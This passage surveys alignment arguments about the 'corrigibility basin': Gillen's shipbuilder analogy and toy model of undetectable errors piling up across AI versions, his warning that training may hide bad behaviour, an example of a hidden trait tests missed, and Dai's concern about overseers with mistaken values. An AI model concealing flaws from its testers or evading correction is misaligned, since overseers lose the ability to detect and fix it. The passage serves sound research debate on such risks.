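In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) objects that people can correct only the errors they can detect. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The storm stands for the point at which an AI system has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

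Suppose, in the simple model, that a tenth of each new error is undetectable and that correction removes half of the detectable error each time. The detectable part then settles at 1.8 units, but the undetectable part grows by 0.1 units per version, so the system reaches the edge of the basin after about 32 versions. Removing all the detectable error left over from earlier versions would delay this only to about the 41st. Gillen also warns that training a model not to show a bad behaviour may hide the cause instead of removing it, which would turn detectable errors into undetectable ones. The owl preference that disappeared without the usual system prompt is a small, real example of an error that a test can miss.

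A commenter on Gillen's post asked why a system in unfamiliar conditions could not report problems as they began. Gillen agreed that it could but expected most such changes to happen too quickly. Another reply pointed out that people often lose a religious faith in stages, which leaves time for others to notice, and Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy. He also agreed that better tools for examining models would improve the chances.

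Even so, he considers this approach "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining flaws that could pass every available test, a method he acknowledges can exaggerate the risk. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a system just because it passes tests, but it doesn't show how often undetectable flaws arise or how quickly they build up.

### When the overseer is wrong

Even if every difference between an AI and its overseer were visible, the overseer might be mistaken about their own values, a problem Wei Dai (2022) raises in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, for example, or refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs. Correction would then move the AI towards the overseer's mistaken values, just as a majority vote moves bits towards whatever value most copies already hold.

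Corrigibility would therefore lead to good values only if people and AI systems together could start from distorted values and still reach the right ones. But Dai argues that if human values have such a broad basin, other approaches would benefit too, including AI systems that learn human values directly, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over them.

One commenter replied that corrigibility at least allows mistakes to be corrected later, while a system that acts on its best guess about human values might make mistakes permanent. Dai answered that an overseer with bad habits of thought could make them permanent too.

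Another commenter suggested building a system that tries to work out values roughly as people do and uses its best current standards to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. If it started close enough to good human reasoning, it might remove mistakes faster than it made new ones, as any restoring step must. The commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and very thin in others, so building such a system would take care. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, since by his generous estimate only three people were working full time on such questions in relation to AI. Testing whether such a system was improving would also be hard, because it requires a standard of correct values independent of the system and its overseers.
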